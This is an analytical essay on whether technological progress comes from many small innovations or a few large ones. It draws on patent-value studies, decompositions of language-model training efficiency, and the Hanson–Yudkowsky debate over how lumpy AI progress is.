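The index was high in the 1930s, in the 1960s and early 1970s, and again in the 1990s and 2000s. Carmakers and telephone companies such as General Motors and AT&T contributed most to the first wave. Chemicals, oil and electronics led the second wave, and computing and telecommunications led the third.

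Kogan and colleagues then compared the index with later growth in output per person and in productivity, allowing for recent growth. The table shows how much each changed in the five years after the index rose by one standard deviation.

| Method | Output | Productivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patent value divided by output | +6.5% | +3.4% |
| Patent value divided by stock market value | +5.5% | +2.1% |
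| Model in which the index and growth affect each other | +1.7% to 2.2% | +0.6% to 1% |

The productivity estimates range from about 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points a year. A change of 0.7 points is large for an economy whose productivity grows by only a percent or two a year.

Private value might rise without any benefit to the economy if companies only took business from one another. Kogan and colleagues found that innovative companies do take business from competitors, but that innovation still adds to growth overall. A company whose own innovation rose by one standard deviation grew by an extra 2.5% to 4.6% over five years, while an equal rise among its competitors reduced its growth by 2.7% to 5.1%. Across listed companies, the net contribution of both effects was positive, at 5% to 23% of growth depending on the measure.

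The link between the index and growth is suggestive, but the data from 1926 to 2010 contain only three waves and 17 separate five-year periods. Share prices also rise when investors expect growth for reasons unrelated to patents. Dividing by stock market value removes the effect of the general level of share prices, but not of their volatility, and higher volatility raises every estimate under this method. Share prices were unusually volatile in the 1930s and around 2000, which may account for part of those two peaks.

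If the waves are real, they probably come from many inventions gaining value together rather than from a few lucky patents. This might happen when a new technology such as computing creates opportunities across several industries. Kogan and colleagues found that most of the slow movement in the index came from changes in the average value of a patent, not in the number granted. Their estimates of patent value have a standard deviation about three times the mean, and cover roughly 21,000 patents a year. If those values were independent, chance would move the yearly average by only about 2%, so larger waves would mean that many values rose together.

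## Tracing measured progress to its sources, from rayon to language models

Researchers start from a measured improvement and work back to the changes that produced it, to find out whether a smooth performance curve comes from many small steps or a few large ones. Older studies of factories found that small changes produced most of the improvement, but a recent study of language models traces most of the gain to a single design change.

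### Rayon, oil refining and solar modules

Samuel Hollander's *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (1965) traced falls in unit costs at DuPont's rayon plants to particular changes in equipment and methods, and classed each change as major or minor by how hard it had been to develop. Minor changes accounted for most of the savings, about 80% by a commonly cited figure. A change that was easy to develop could still save a lot of money, so this figure doesn't show that each saving was small. Hollander thought that minor changes would eventually run out unless a major one opened new possibilities.

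John Enos reached a similar result in *Petroleum Progress and Profits* (1962), a history of the processes for cracking heavy oil into petrol. He found that introducing a new process lowered costs by less than engineers' later work to enlarge and improve it. But nobody could have improved catalytic cracking before someone invented it, so the original invention looks much more important if it gets some credit for the later savings.

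*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) uses an engineering formula for the cost of a solar module, with variables such as the module's efficiency, the amount of silicon in it and the size of the factory. It calculates how much each variable contributed to the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012. Higher efficiency contributed most, at almost 25%. Among the broader causes, research and development mattered most over the whole period, though economies of scale became nearly as important after 2001.

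When the causes of an improvement multiply together, the amount credited to each can depend on the order in which they are counted. Suppose a square metre of solar module costs $400 and produces 100 watts, or $4.00 a watt. Manufacturers then halve the cost per square metre and raise output to 150 watts, which lowers the cost to $1.33 a watt. If the cheaper manufacturing is counted first, it saved $2.00 a watt and the higher output saved $0.67. If the higher output is counted first, each saved $1.33. Logarithms give the same split in either order. The cost per watt fell by a factor of 3, so cheaper manufacturing contributed ln 2/ln 3, or 63%, of the improvement and higher output contributed ln 1.5/ln 3, or 37%.

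The solar study shows that no single variable dominated, but it doesn't show how much any one invention contributed. Many separate inventions raised module efficiency, and a single invention can change several variables at once. For language models, researchers can test each invention by training a model with and without it.

### How much more efficient training became

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. Developers can reduce the loss by giving the network more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or by training it on more text. Both require more computation, which researchers count in arithmetic operations. Better methods can reduce the loss without extra computation. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the computation needed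 to reach the same result.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the total gain from the published results of about 230 models. They fitted the formula

L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β,

with N_eff = N exp[g(Y − Y₀)] and D_eff = D exp[h(Y − Y₀)].

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and Y is the year. The exponential terms represent better methods as if they enlarged the model and its training text every year, at rates g and h.

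Across the versions of the formula that Ho and colleagues tried, the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every 7.5 months. From 2014 to 2023, that rate gives a gain of about 22,000 times. But the 95% interval for the halving time runs from 1.7 to 22.5 months, and at the slow end the nine-year gain would be only about 28 times. Ho and colleagues call the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation, because nothing in their data shows a gain of even 10,000 times.

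The formula also assumes a steady rate of progress, so the result can't be evidence that progress was steady. When Ho and colleagues let the rate change at the start of 2017, progress looked much faster after that date than before it. Letting the rate change at the start of the other years they tried made little difference.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho later described another weakness of the formula. It treats all developers as having equally good methods at any given time, but a developer with a large computing budget may also have better methods. He cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true progress could be up to nine times slower.

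### Removing one change at a time

To find the missing detail, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained a small modern language model with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. They estimated the last row of the table from other studies.

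| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
| --- | --- |
| Rescaling signals before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A better rule for adjusting parameters (AdamW instead of stochastic gradient descent) | 1.67 |
| A newer way to encode the order of tokens (rotary encoding) | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| A simpler formula for rescaling signals (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
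| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | Under 1.05 |
| Using only part of the network for each token ("mixture of experts") | About 2 |

These gains are small, and a few changes account for most of them. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the papers that first proposed an improvement usually reported a larger gain than later comparisons did. Algorithms in general have also improved unevenly. According to Ho and colleagues, Sherry and Thompson surveyed more than 100 families of algorithms and found that many had stagnated while others improved massively.

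Gains measured one at a time also overstate the total. If gains multiplied, as in the last section's model, reversing four of these changes together (the order of rescaling, token encoding, activation function and adjustment schedule) should have made training 3.55 times less efficient, but the actual factor was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. A component can therefore seem essential when researchers remove it alone, even though the older components worked reasonably well together.

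### Two changes that account for most of the gain

Gundlach and colleagues found much larger gains from two other changes. One was the switch from long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) to Transformers. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a memory of fixed size. A Transformer, introduced in 2017, can directly use every earlier token in the stretch of text it is processing.

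The other change is in how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase for a larger model. Under their rule, ten times as much computation should go to a model with about 5.4 times as many parameters, trained on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that both should grow at about the same rate, a correction researchers call the Chinchilla rebalancing. For the same tenfold increase, each would grow about 3.2 times.

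Under Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the rebalancing cuts the necessary computation by a factor of about 1.2 at a budget of 10²⁰ operations, 3.4 at 10²² and 7.3 at 10²³. Ho and colleagues earlier estimated a factor of 2 to 4 for the leading models of their time. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, describes the rebalancing as correcting a mistake. He suggests that the correction took two years partly because the mistake did little harm until models were very large and finding it required many expensive training runs.

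Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs and Transformers by training both at a range of small sizes and projecting the results to the computing budgets of leading models in 2023. In the current version of their study, all the changes together give a gain of 3,360 times over an LSTM. The table uses logarithms to divide this total among the changes, as in the solar example.

| Change | Gain | Natural logarithm | Share of total |
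| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 5.86 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 1.31 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.95 | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360 | 8.12 | 100% |

The first two rows add up to 88%. Most of "everything else" comes from mixture of experts, which contributes a factor of about 2, while the smaller changes together contribute about 1.3. The first version of the study gave a total of 6,930, with 89% from the Transformer and the rebalancing. Revising the experiments halved the total but barely changed the shares.

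A share of 72% is hard to reconcile with the simplest model of smooth progress, in which the logarithms of gains follow an exponential distribution. The reconstruction contains seven changes, counting the four small ones separately. If seven independent gains followed that model, the largest would contribute 37% of the logarithmic total on average, and would exceed 72% only about once in 300 cases. Seven changes in one technology are too few to establish how performance gains are distributed, but they show that a single step can dominate even on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the relative size of large gains.

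### How one invention can look like steady progress

A new method can improve language models in two ways, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains with a straight line relating a model's capability to the logarithm of its training computation. The method can raise the whole line, which gives the same gain at every level of computation, or make the line steeper, so that the gain grows with computation.

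The Transformer made the line steeper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for Transformers, where C is the amount of computation. To match a Transformer trained with C operations, an LSTM therefore needs more computation by a factor that grows as

advantage ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = C^0.39.

Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. In the first version of the experiments, the advantage was 6.3-fold at about 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. The four smaller changes hardly altered the exponent, which is 0.089 for a Transformer without them. By the same calculation, their advantage would less than double over a millionfold increase in computation.

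The computation used to train leading models grew about 4.2 times a year. With an exponent of 0.39, the advantage over an LSTM grows by about 75% a year, even if nobody invents anything new. Gundlach and colleagues project about 63%. Either way, the measured gain rises along a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart because developers increased their computing budgets steadily.

Byrnes illustrates the confusion this can cause. Suppose developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and change nothing else until 2025, while the Transformer's advantage grows tenfold because models get larger. Ho and colleagues' method would count that growth as algorithmic progress of about 39% a year, although the algorithms had not changed since 2018.

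The growth of the Transformer's advantage with scale explains progress in the years after the switch better than it explains the switch itself. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a projection from the first version of the study that put the advantage at about 91 times at the scale of the original 2017 Transformer. The same version put it at 846 times by 2025, so roughly two thirds of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, should have been available immediately. If all developers had switched at once, measured progress would have jumped. The faster progress that Ho and colleagues found after the start of 2017 may be a trace of such a jump, but they had few models from before that year.

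Forethought also calculates how much slower progress would have been if computing budgets had stayed the same. In the first version of the study, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from the LSTM to the best methods of 2025 at the budgets developers actually had. At a fixed budget of 10¹⁸ operations, it would have risen 155-fold, with nearly all of the gain coming from the switch to Transformers. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7.

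But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that new algorithms favoured large models because developers were building larger ones. If budgets had stayed fixed, researchers might have put more effort into methods that work well at small scale, as some university laboratories do. The figure of 155 would then understate the progress that was possible.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger Transformers with mixture of experts gets steadily more efficient relative to an LSTM. If the gain from mixture of experts doesn't depend on scale, the same series stays about twice as efficient as otherwise identical Transformers without it, so its rate of progress relative to them is zero. A forecaster who extends the LSTM curve may predict large gains over a design that nobody still uses and learn nothing about gains over current models.

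### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

The figure of 352 is extrapolated from much smaller experiments. The largest Transformer tested had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, while a leading model in 2023 used about 10²², or 100,000 times as much. A small error in the exponents would therefore change the result greatly.

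Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger. If the loss at 10¹⁶ operations stays at its measured value, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860 times. If only the exponent changes, the gain ranges from 17 to 2.16 million times, but much of that spread comes from formulas that no longer match the experiments. The shares are more stable than the total. If the switch from LSTMs to the Transformer accounts for the whole difference between 485 and 35,860, the Transformer's share of the logarithmic gain ranges from about 64% to 78%.

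Statistical error in the fitted exponents is much smaller than 25%. A more serious concern is that the LSTMs may have had poor settings. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, but have published little about large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues concede that an exhaustive search for better settings could shrink the gap. They give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters. Researchers long thought it unsuitable for Transformers, until later work found settings that made it nearly competitive.

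Earlier experiments give mixed support for a difference in exponents. In 2021, Droppo and Elibol found that Transformer speech models improved faster with scale than LSTM speech models. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues found little difference between several designs, including an LSTM-Transformer hybrid, though they varied the amount of training data instead of total computation.

The experiments could also understate the Transformer's advantage. Each training passage was only 128 tokens long, and Ho and colleagues note that Transformers may be better suited than LSTMs to long passages. Testing on longer passages might also raise the value of newer ways to encode token order.

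Ho and colleagues estimate a far lower gain from the Transformer, 9.6 times, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. That would be about 23% of their total gain on a logarithmic scale. However, in their formula the Transformer can reduce the loss only by a fixed percentage, so its estimated gain rises only from 8.4 times at 10²² operations to 9.6 at 10²⁵. Any further growth in its advantage would be counted in the yearly trend. They also tried formulas in which the exponents change over time, and these fitted almost as well, so we can't tell from the published results of past models which formula is right.

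The gain from mixture of experts is uncertain too. Gundlach and colleagues assume a factor of 2 at every scale, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with computation. It is 7-fold at 10²² operations in one study and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other. With a factor of 7 instead of 2, the total gain would be about 11,800 and the Transformer's share would fall to 63%, while the combined share of all the changes that depend on scale would rise to about 97%.

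The comparison with 22,000 is inexact because the two totals cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues treat 22,000 as the gain from 2012 to 2023, the period their own total covers, and so find a gap of about 6.5 times. But Ho and colleagues calculated it from 2014. At their yearly rate, the gain from 2012 would be about 200,000, and the gap would be about 60 times. Better data or many small changes that nobody has tested could explain the gap, but Ho and colleagues may also have overestimated the total.

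### The case for better data

Gundlach and colleagues judged every method by its loss on text from the same collection, so their experiments could not measure gains from better training data. They interpret other studies as showing that most common collections of web text differ in efficiency by less than a factor of 3, though the makers of one collection report a tenfold gain.

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data is the main cause of progress. He compares the Qwen3 models with the older Llama 2 models. Qwen3 trained on huge amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which its developers designed to raise its scores on standard tests. Llama 2 trained mostly on ordinary web pages, so it probably knows more about things that are rarely tested, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

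Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the claim directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one publicly known recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection that a trained classifier had filtered for quality. They trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

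Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 66% of the combined gain and recipes for 34%.

Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because the sum of a fixed effect for the recipe and another for the text explains 88% of the variation in scores. But switching to both the latest recipe and the latest text improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, which is less than the 44 times that multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give. Gundlach and colleagues' components likewise showed a larger total gain when measured separately than when combined.

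This study and the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues can both be right, because the two changes that dominate the reconstruction, the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla rebalancing of parameters and text, can't appear in Patel and Han's results. Patel and Han start in 2019, after the switch, and choose the best balance of parameters and text for every combination they train. At 10¹⁹ operations, the rebalancing would make almost no difference anyway. In both studies, the architectural changes that followed the Transformer brought only modest gains in efficiency.

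Patel and Han warn that their result may not hold for large models. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit more from careful filtering, while large ones may do better with more text even if much of it is poor. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as computation grows, until using all the text works best. Small experiments also can't measure the benefit of the many design changes that let developers train very large models without the process breaking down. The results depend on the choice of tests too. Models trained on the Pile, which is rich in scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, scored much worse than those trained on OpenWebText, perhaps because the tests reward general knowledge in ordinary English.

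In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho thinks that both data and growth with scale matter. He notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, which better data explains more easily than growth with scale does. However, part of the gain from data depends on computation that the usual figures leave out. When developers train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation, they usually count only the small model's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its larger predecessor's capabilities with about 3% of the training computation, but it could not have been trained without that predecessor.

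The cost of matching GPT-2 offers a rough check on these breakdowns. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. By early 2026 the programmer Andrej Karpathy had matched its scores on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests with his model nanochat, which cost $73 to train, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests how this 600-fold drop could break down.

| Source | Factor | Share of the logarithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
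| Better data | 8 | 33% |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Software better adapted to the hardware | 2.5 | 14% |

Only the total in the table comes from actual costs. Byrnes based the hardware factor on a published trend and chose the others to show that his view of progress was plausible, so the table is an illustration rather than a measurement. It covers a period in which every model was a Transformer, and no single source contributes half of the improvement.

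### Progress at the frontier and below it

The breakdown differs again for commercial models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Thompson and Fischl-Lanzoni, 2026) separated the effects of computation, progress shared by the whole field and advantages particular to one developer. Its data covered 809 models from 2022 to 2025, according to MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026).

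The computation used to train frontier language models grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while algorithmic progress shared across developers raised efficiency by a factor of 7.5. Efficiency varied more between developers, some of whom needed up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same capability. Below the frontier, the computation needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. Shared progress, developers' own methods and features of individual models all contributed.

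Slow adoption can therefore smooth the curve for the whole field, as it does with new machines, even if individual developers make large jumps. Mertens and colleagues can't identify the inventions behind a developer's advantage, so the factor of 61 could come from one important method or from dozens of small ones.

### Reasoning models

None of these breakdowns covers the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and successful attempts become more likely. The first such models appeared in late 2024, after the period Gundlach and colleagues studied. Mertens and colleagues left them out, and Patel and Han examined only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Patel and Han say that much of the last two years' progress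 has come from reinforcement learning.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that the shift to reasoning improved performance on difficult science and mathematics tests, such as GPQA and MATH, about as much as using ten times the pretraining computation would have. They attributed roughly half of the benefit to the new training and half to the longer answers. That split is uncertain because the newly trained model still wrote out about twice as much working as the original when its separate reasoning step was switched off.

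The estimated gain from reasoning, a factor of 10, is larger than the gain from any change in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction except the Transformer. If the two estimates could be multiplied, reasoning would account for 22% of the logarithmic total, and the Transformer's share would fall from 72% to 56%. But one estimate concerns scores on difficult problems and the other concerns the prediction of ordinary text. Reasoning also makes every answer take more computation, which a measure of training efficiency leaves out. The gain from reasoning may also grow with scale. Forethought notes that reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, and that small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. No experiment has yet measured how the gain changes with computation.

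## Whether one AI insight could be far larger than the rest

Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the measured gain in training efficiency to one invention, the Transformer. If a future insight brought an even larger gain, the first team to find it might take a large lead over its rivals. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began arguing on their shared blog about how likely this is.

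Hanson expects rapid change once AI can replace most workers, but he expects many teams and systems to share in it. He argues that one team could jump far ahead only if AI progress were unusually "lumpy", arriving in fewer and larger steps than progress elsewhere. He reads the research on innovation as showing that most value comes from many small innovations, and thinks computer science has followed the same pattern so far. He grants that there are exceptions, such as nuclear weapons.

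Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind announced in 2017, as a counterexample. It learned by playing against itself and became stronger than predecessors that had learned from human games. Yudkowsky stressed how quickly it improved without human knowledge of the game. Hanson replied that one large gain should hardly change anyone's estimate of the whole distribution of gains, just as one large earthquake should hardly change estimates of how often large earthquakes occur, though two large gains in a row would impress him more.

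### Do the patent studies contradict Hanson?

A small proportion of inventions can account for much of the total value without any single one mattering much. The top 1% of a million patents is 10,000 patents. Under a lognormal distribution with σ = 2, the top 1% of inventions account for 37% of the value, while the largest of a million typically accounts for only about 0.2%. Hanson's premise can therefore be consistent with the inventor surveys, in which the top 1% of patents account for an estimated 38% to 53% of the value.

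If the values of inventions follow a power law with a tail index of 0.7, their total averages only 3.3 times the largest single value, however many inventions there are. Hanson's premise would then be wrong. Whether the patent evidence supports him depends on the shape of the upper tail, which economists still dispute.

The patent studies also measure money, while Hanson's conclusion concerns what AI systems can do. Even extreme inequality in patent values would not show that technical advances are equally unequal in size. Studies that trace technical progress directly give mixed results. Minor changes produced most of the savings at DuPont's rayon plants, as Hanson would expect, but the Transformer accounts for a larger share of the gains in language models than his view suggests.

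### Looking for large insights in citation counts

In 2018 Hanson proposed a way to test whether machine learning advances in larger steps than other fields. If it does, a few of its papers should receive an unusually large share of the citations. A review in *Science* had reported that citation counts in most disciplines follow nearly the same curve, close to a lognormal, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its discipline and year. If 2% of papers in a field that averages 10 citations have more than 60, about 2% in a field that averages 40 should have more than 240. Hanson expected recent machine learning papers to follow roughly the same curve, but gave no figures for them.

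He also asked whether patents in computing are more unequal than others. The evidence suggests they are not. In the InnoS&T survey of inventors, patent values in electrical engineering were more unequal than in mechanical engineering but less unequal than in biotechnology and drugs. Sanditov's model of citation feedback fitted data-processing patents with the same exponent as US patents in general. But these patents date from long before modern language models, and many advances in machine learning appear in papers or stay inside companies.

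Hanson acknowledged that the test could fail if citations depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. Suppose the best paper is 100 times as important as the second best in one field, but only 1.1 times as important in another. If the best paper always gets about twice as many citations as the second best, the two fields will look the same in citation data. Hanson thought it would be a surprising coincidence if citations worked this way.

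It may be less surprising than he thought, because Sanditov's model reproduced the citation counts of US patents with feedback alone. If similar feedback operates in every discipline, citation curves could look alike even where the advances differ greatly in size.

The relation between citations and importance may also vary between fields. If importance rises with citations to the power b, the σ of importance is b times the σ of citations. Suppose two fields both have a citation σ of 1.1, but b is 1 in the first and 2 in the second. Their importance σ would be 1.1 and 2.2, and the top 1% of advances would hold about 11% of total importance in the first field and about 45% in the second.

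An unusually unequal distribution of citations in machine learning would still be some evidence for Yudkowsky's view. An ordinary distribution would be weaker evidence for Hanson's, partly because companies have good reason not to publish their most valuable methods, and partly because past citations can't reflect an insight that nobody has had yet.

### The odds of a much larger idea

A simple model shows how strongly the chance of a far larger idea depends on the tail of the size distribution. Suppose the sizes of ideas are independent draws from a Pareto distribution with tail index α, and that researchers have had n ideas and are about to have m more. How likely is the best new idea to be more than k times as large as the best so far?

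Under a Pareto distribution, multiplying a threshold by k makes it k^α times harder to exceed. Beating the best of n ideas by a factor of k is therefore about as hard as beating the best of nk^α ideas by any margin. Since all draws have the same chance of being the largest, the chance that one of the m new ideas succeeds is

P = m / (m + nk^α).

This approximation is accurate when m and n are large. The table applies it to an idea more than ten times as large as any before. The last column shows 10^(1/α), the factor by which the typical best idea grows when researchers have ten times as many ideas.

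| Tail index α | Chance with as many new ideas as old | Chance with ten times as many new ideas | Typical best of ten times as many ideas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 17% | 67% | 27 times as large |
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 10 times |
| 1.5 | 3% | 24% | 4.6 times |
| 2 | 1% | 9% | 3.2 times |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1% | 2.2 times |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in a billion | 1.3 times |

Published tail indices span this whole range, from below 1 for money returns to above 10 for the productivity data that Kortum reports.

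If the value of ideas follows a lognormal distribution, an idea far larger than all earlier ones becomes less likely as a field matures. With σ = 2, the chance that the second thousand ideas include one ten times as large as the best of the first thousand is about 1.3%. The chance that the second million include one ten times as large as the best of the first million is about 0.2%. Under a Pareto distribution the two chances would be the same, so a long history of research makes such an idea less likely only if the tail thins out.

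The model also helps to judge how much evidence AlphaGo Zero provides. Hanson's comparison with earthquakes works because seismologists have long-term data and know roughly how often large earthquakes occur. Nobody has such data for AI insights. To someone unsure whether α is 1 or 3, a single tenfold record would be informative, because it is 91 times as likely if α is 1.

The example is much weaker evidence if it was chosen because it was striking. If researchers were working on 50 separate problems, the chance of a tenfold record on at least one of them would be 99% if α is 1 and 5% if α is 3, a ratio of only 20. With 1,000 problems, the chance would be 63% even if α is 3. Skill at Go also has no natural unit, so it isn't clear whether AlphaGo Zero was ten times as good as its predecessors or 10% better.

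### More ideas from automated research

The last column of the table matters if AI takes over more of the research, because AI could produce many more ideas. With ten times as many ideas, the best one would usually be ten times as large at α = 1, but only about twice as large at α = 3. The idea also has to be tested before anyone can use it, and testing is expensive when it requires a large training run.

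Cunningham argues that the benefit of AI then depends on whether the field has a structure that lets researchers predict what will work. If every design is an independent draw, AI can't help choose between them. A laboratory with ten times as many ideas but only twice as many tests would raise the typical value of the best idea it finds by a factor of 2^(1/α), not 10^(1/α). But if AI could reliably discard the worst 80% of the ideas, the same number of tests would be enough to find the best one.

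There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside the AI company Anthropic in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's main capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

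We can infer little about the size of individual ideas from this speed-up. In the Pareto model, the value of the best idea grows at rate g/α, where g is the growth rate of the number of ideas tried so far. Doubling g doubles the pace of progress whether α is 1 or 10. Either many small improvements or a few large ones could therefore explain METR's finding.

The number of ideas also probably rises much less than the amount of code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), of METR, points out that coding is only part of a researcher's job. He concludes that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's effective output, although some of his colleagues disagree. If twice the output meant twice as many tested ideas, the typical best idea would be twice as large at α = 1 and 26% larger at α = 3.

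### Why a tail index from patents doesn't apply to AI

The table's odds for 0.7, the figure Silverberg and Verspagen found for money returns, may not apply to AI insights. Differences in market size account for perhaps a third to two thirds of the variation in patent values, and they have nothing to do with how much an idea improves an AI system. Many AI insights are also mathematical methods or programs, which many countries refuse to patent, so patent samples may leave them out.

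A tail index estimated from AI research would depend on the unit of measurement. The part of a Transformer's loss that training can remove falls as computation to the power −0.093, so an idea equivalent to a tenfold increase in computation cuts it by only 19%. If compute-equivalent gains had a tail index of 1, the factors by which the same ideas reduce the loss would have an index of 1/0.093, or about 11. The ideas would therefore look extremely unequal when measured in computation but almost equal when measured by their effect on the loss.

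Neither scale measures how much more useful work a system can do. A small fall in loss might make no practical difference, or it might let a model finish a long task that it used to fail halfway through. The odds in the table are best read as a range of possibilities, with no strong reason to prefer one row.

### Waiting for the next Transformer

Some critics of language models believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task, needs a new approach and is therefore far away. Scott Alexander disputes the second step in his essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will typically last about t more. The chance that it ends within the next s years is

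s / (t + s).

The Transformer was nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an advance that important within about five years. He thinks the wait may be shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown fast and AI will increasingly help them.

Some readers objected that a forecast from a single interval is close to guesswork, and that the gaps between major advances in AI have been getting shorter. Others found it odd that the predicted wait grows with each passing year. This growth is reasonable when nothing else is known, because a long wait is evidence that such advances are rare, but AI researchers have other information.

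Lindy's Law is a special case of the record odds. With k = 1, the chance that the next m ideas include a new record, after n ideas so far, is m/(m + n) under any continuous distribution. If ideas arrive at a constant rate and the Transformer is the best of the past nine years, the chance of beating it in the next three is 3/12, or 25%. If it is the best since the first neural networks some 70 years ago, the chance is 4%. But research has grown, and if the cumulative number of ideas rises by 10% a year, the chance over three years is again 25%.

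With the same 10% growth, an idea ten times as large has only about a 3% chance of arriving within three years at α = 1, and 0.03% at α = 3. Alexander's argument makes another advance on the scale of the Transformer plausible fairly soon, but it gives no reason to expect a far larger one.

Steven Byrnes expects an AI insight far larger than the rest. In *Foom & Doom 1*, which he wrote before Alexander's essay, he argues that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that language models lack. His main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to fit in a small genome, yet people with essentially the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors invented farming, science and computers. Byrnes guesses that an AI with a similar learning algorithm could train on a single consumer graphics chip, using a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. That thousandfold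 gain would be about three times the 352-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for the Transformer, and the resulting system would also be far more capable.

Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in technologies with huge profit potential are rare, especially ones that somebody could have made years earlier. His examples include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. The brain is good evidence that another powerful learning algorithm exists, but weaker evidence that researchers will find it in one step. A modern language model also looks simple when described briefly, yet it took many researchers years to develop. Byrnes's conclusion also depends on his belief that language models will never reach superintelligence, which he states but does not defend in the essay.

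### A large insight without a sudden jump

Large insights often start with small effects. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 was useful for little except pumping water out of mines, and engineers needed most of a century to make steam engines practical for transport. The Transformer's advantage also grew as developers built larger models. Alexander notes that five years passed between its invention and ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to scale it up.

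That delay could be much shorter next time, because the largest laboratories already have the computing power. If a new method cut the necessary computation by a factor of 100 at current scale, a laboratory could use it on existing machines at once. Computing budgets for training leading models have grown about 4.2 times a year, so the gain would equal more than three years of that growth. Alexander expects a new method to continue progress from wherever language models stop, at about the same rate, but that would happen only if the method worked poorly at first or its advantage took time to develop.

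A jump can also be delayed because people are slow to recognize an insight's value. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but more than a decade passed before others developed it into a drug for serious infections. In AI, the Chinchilla rebalancing came two years after the advice it corrected. An insight that looks unimpressive in small experiments may go unused after publication until somebody risks a large training run on it.

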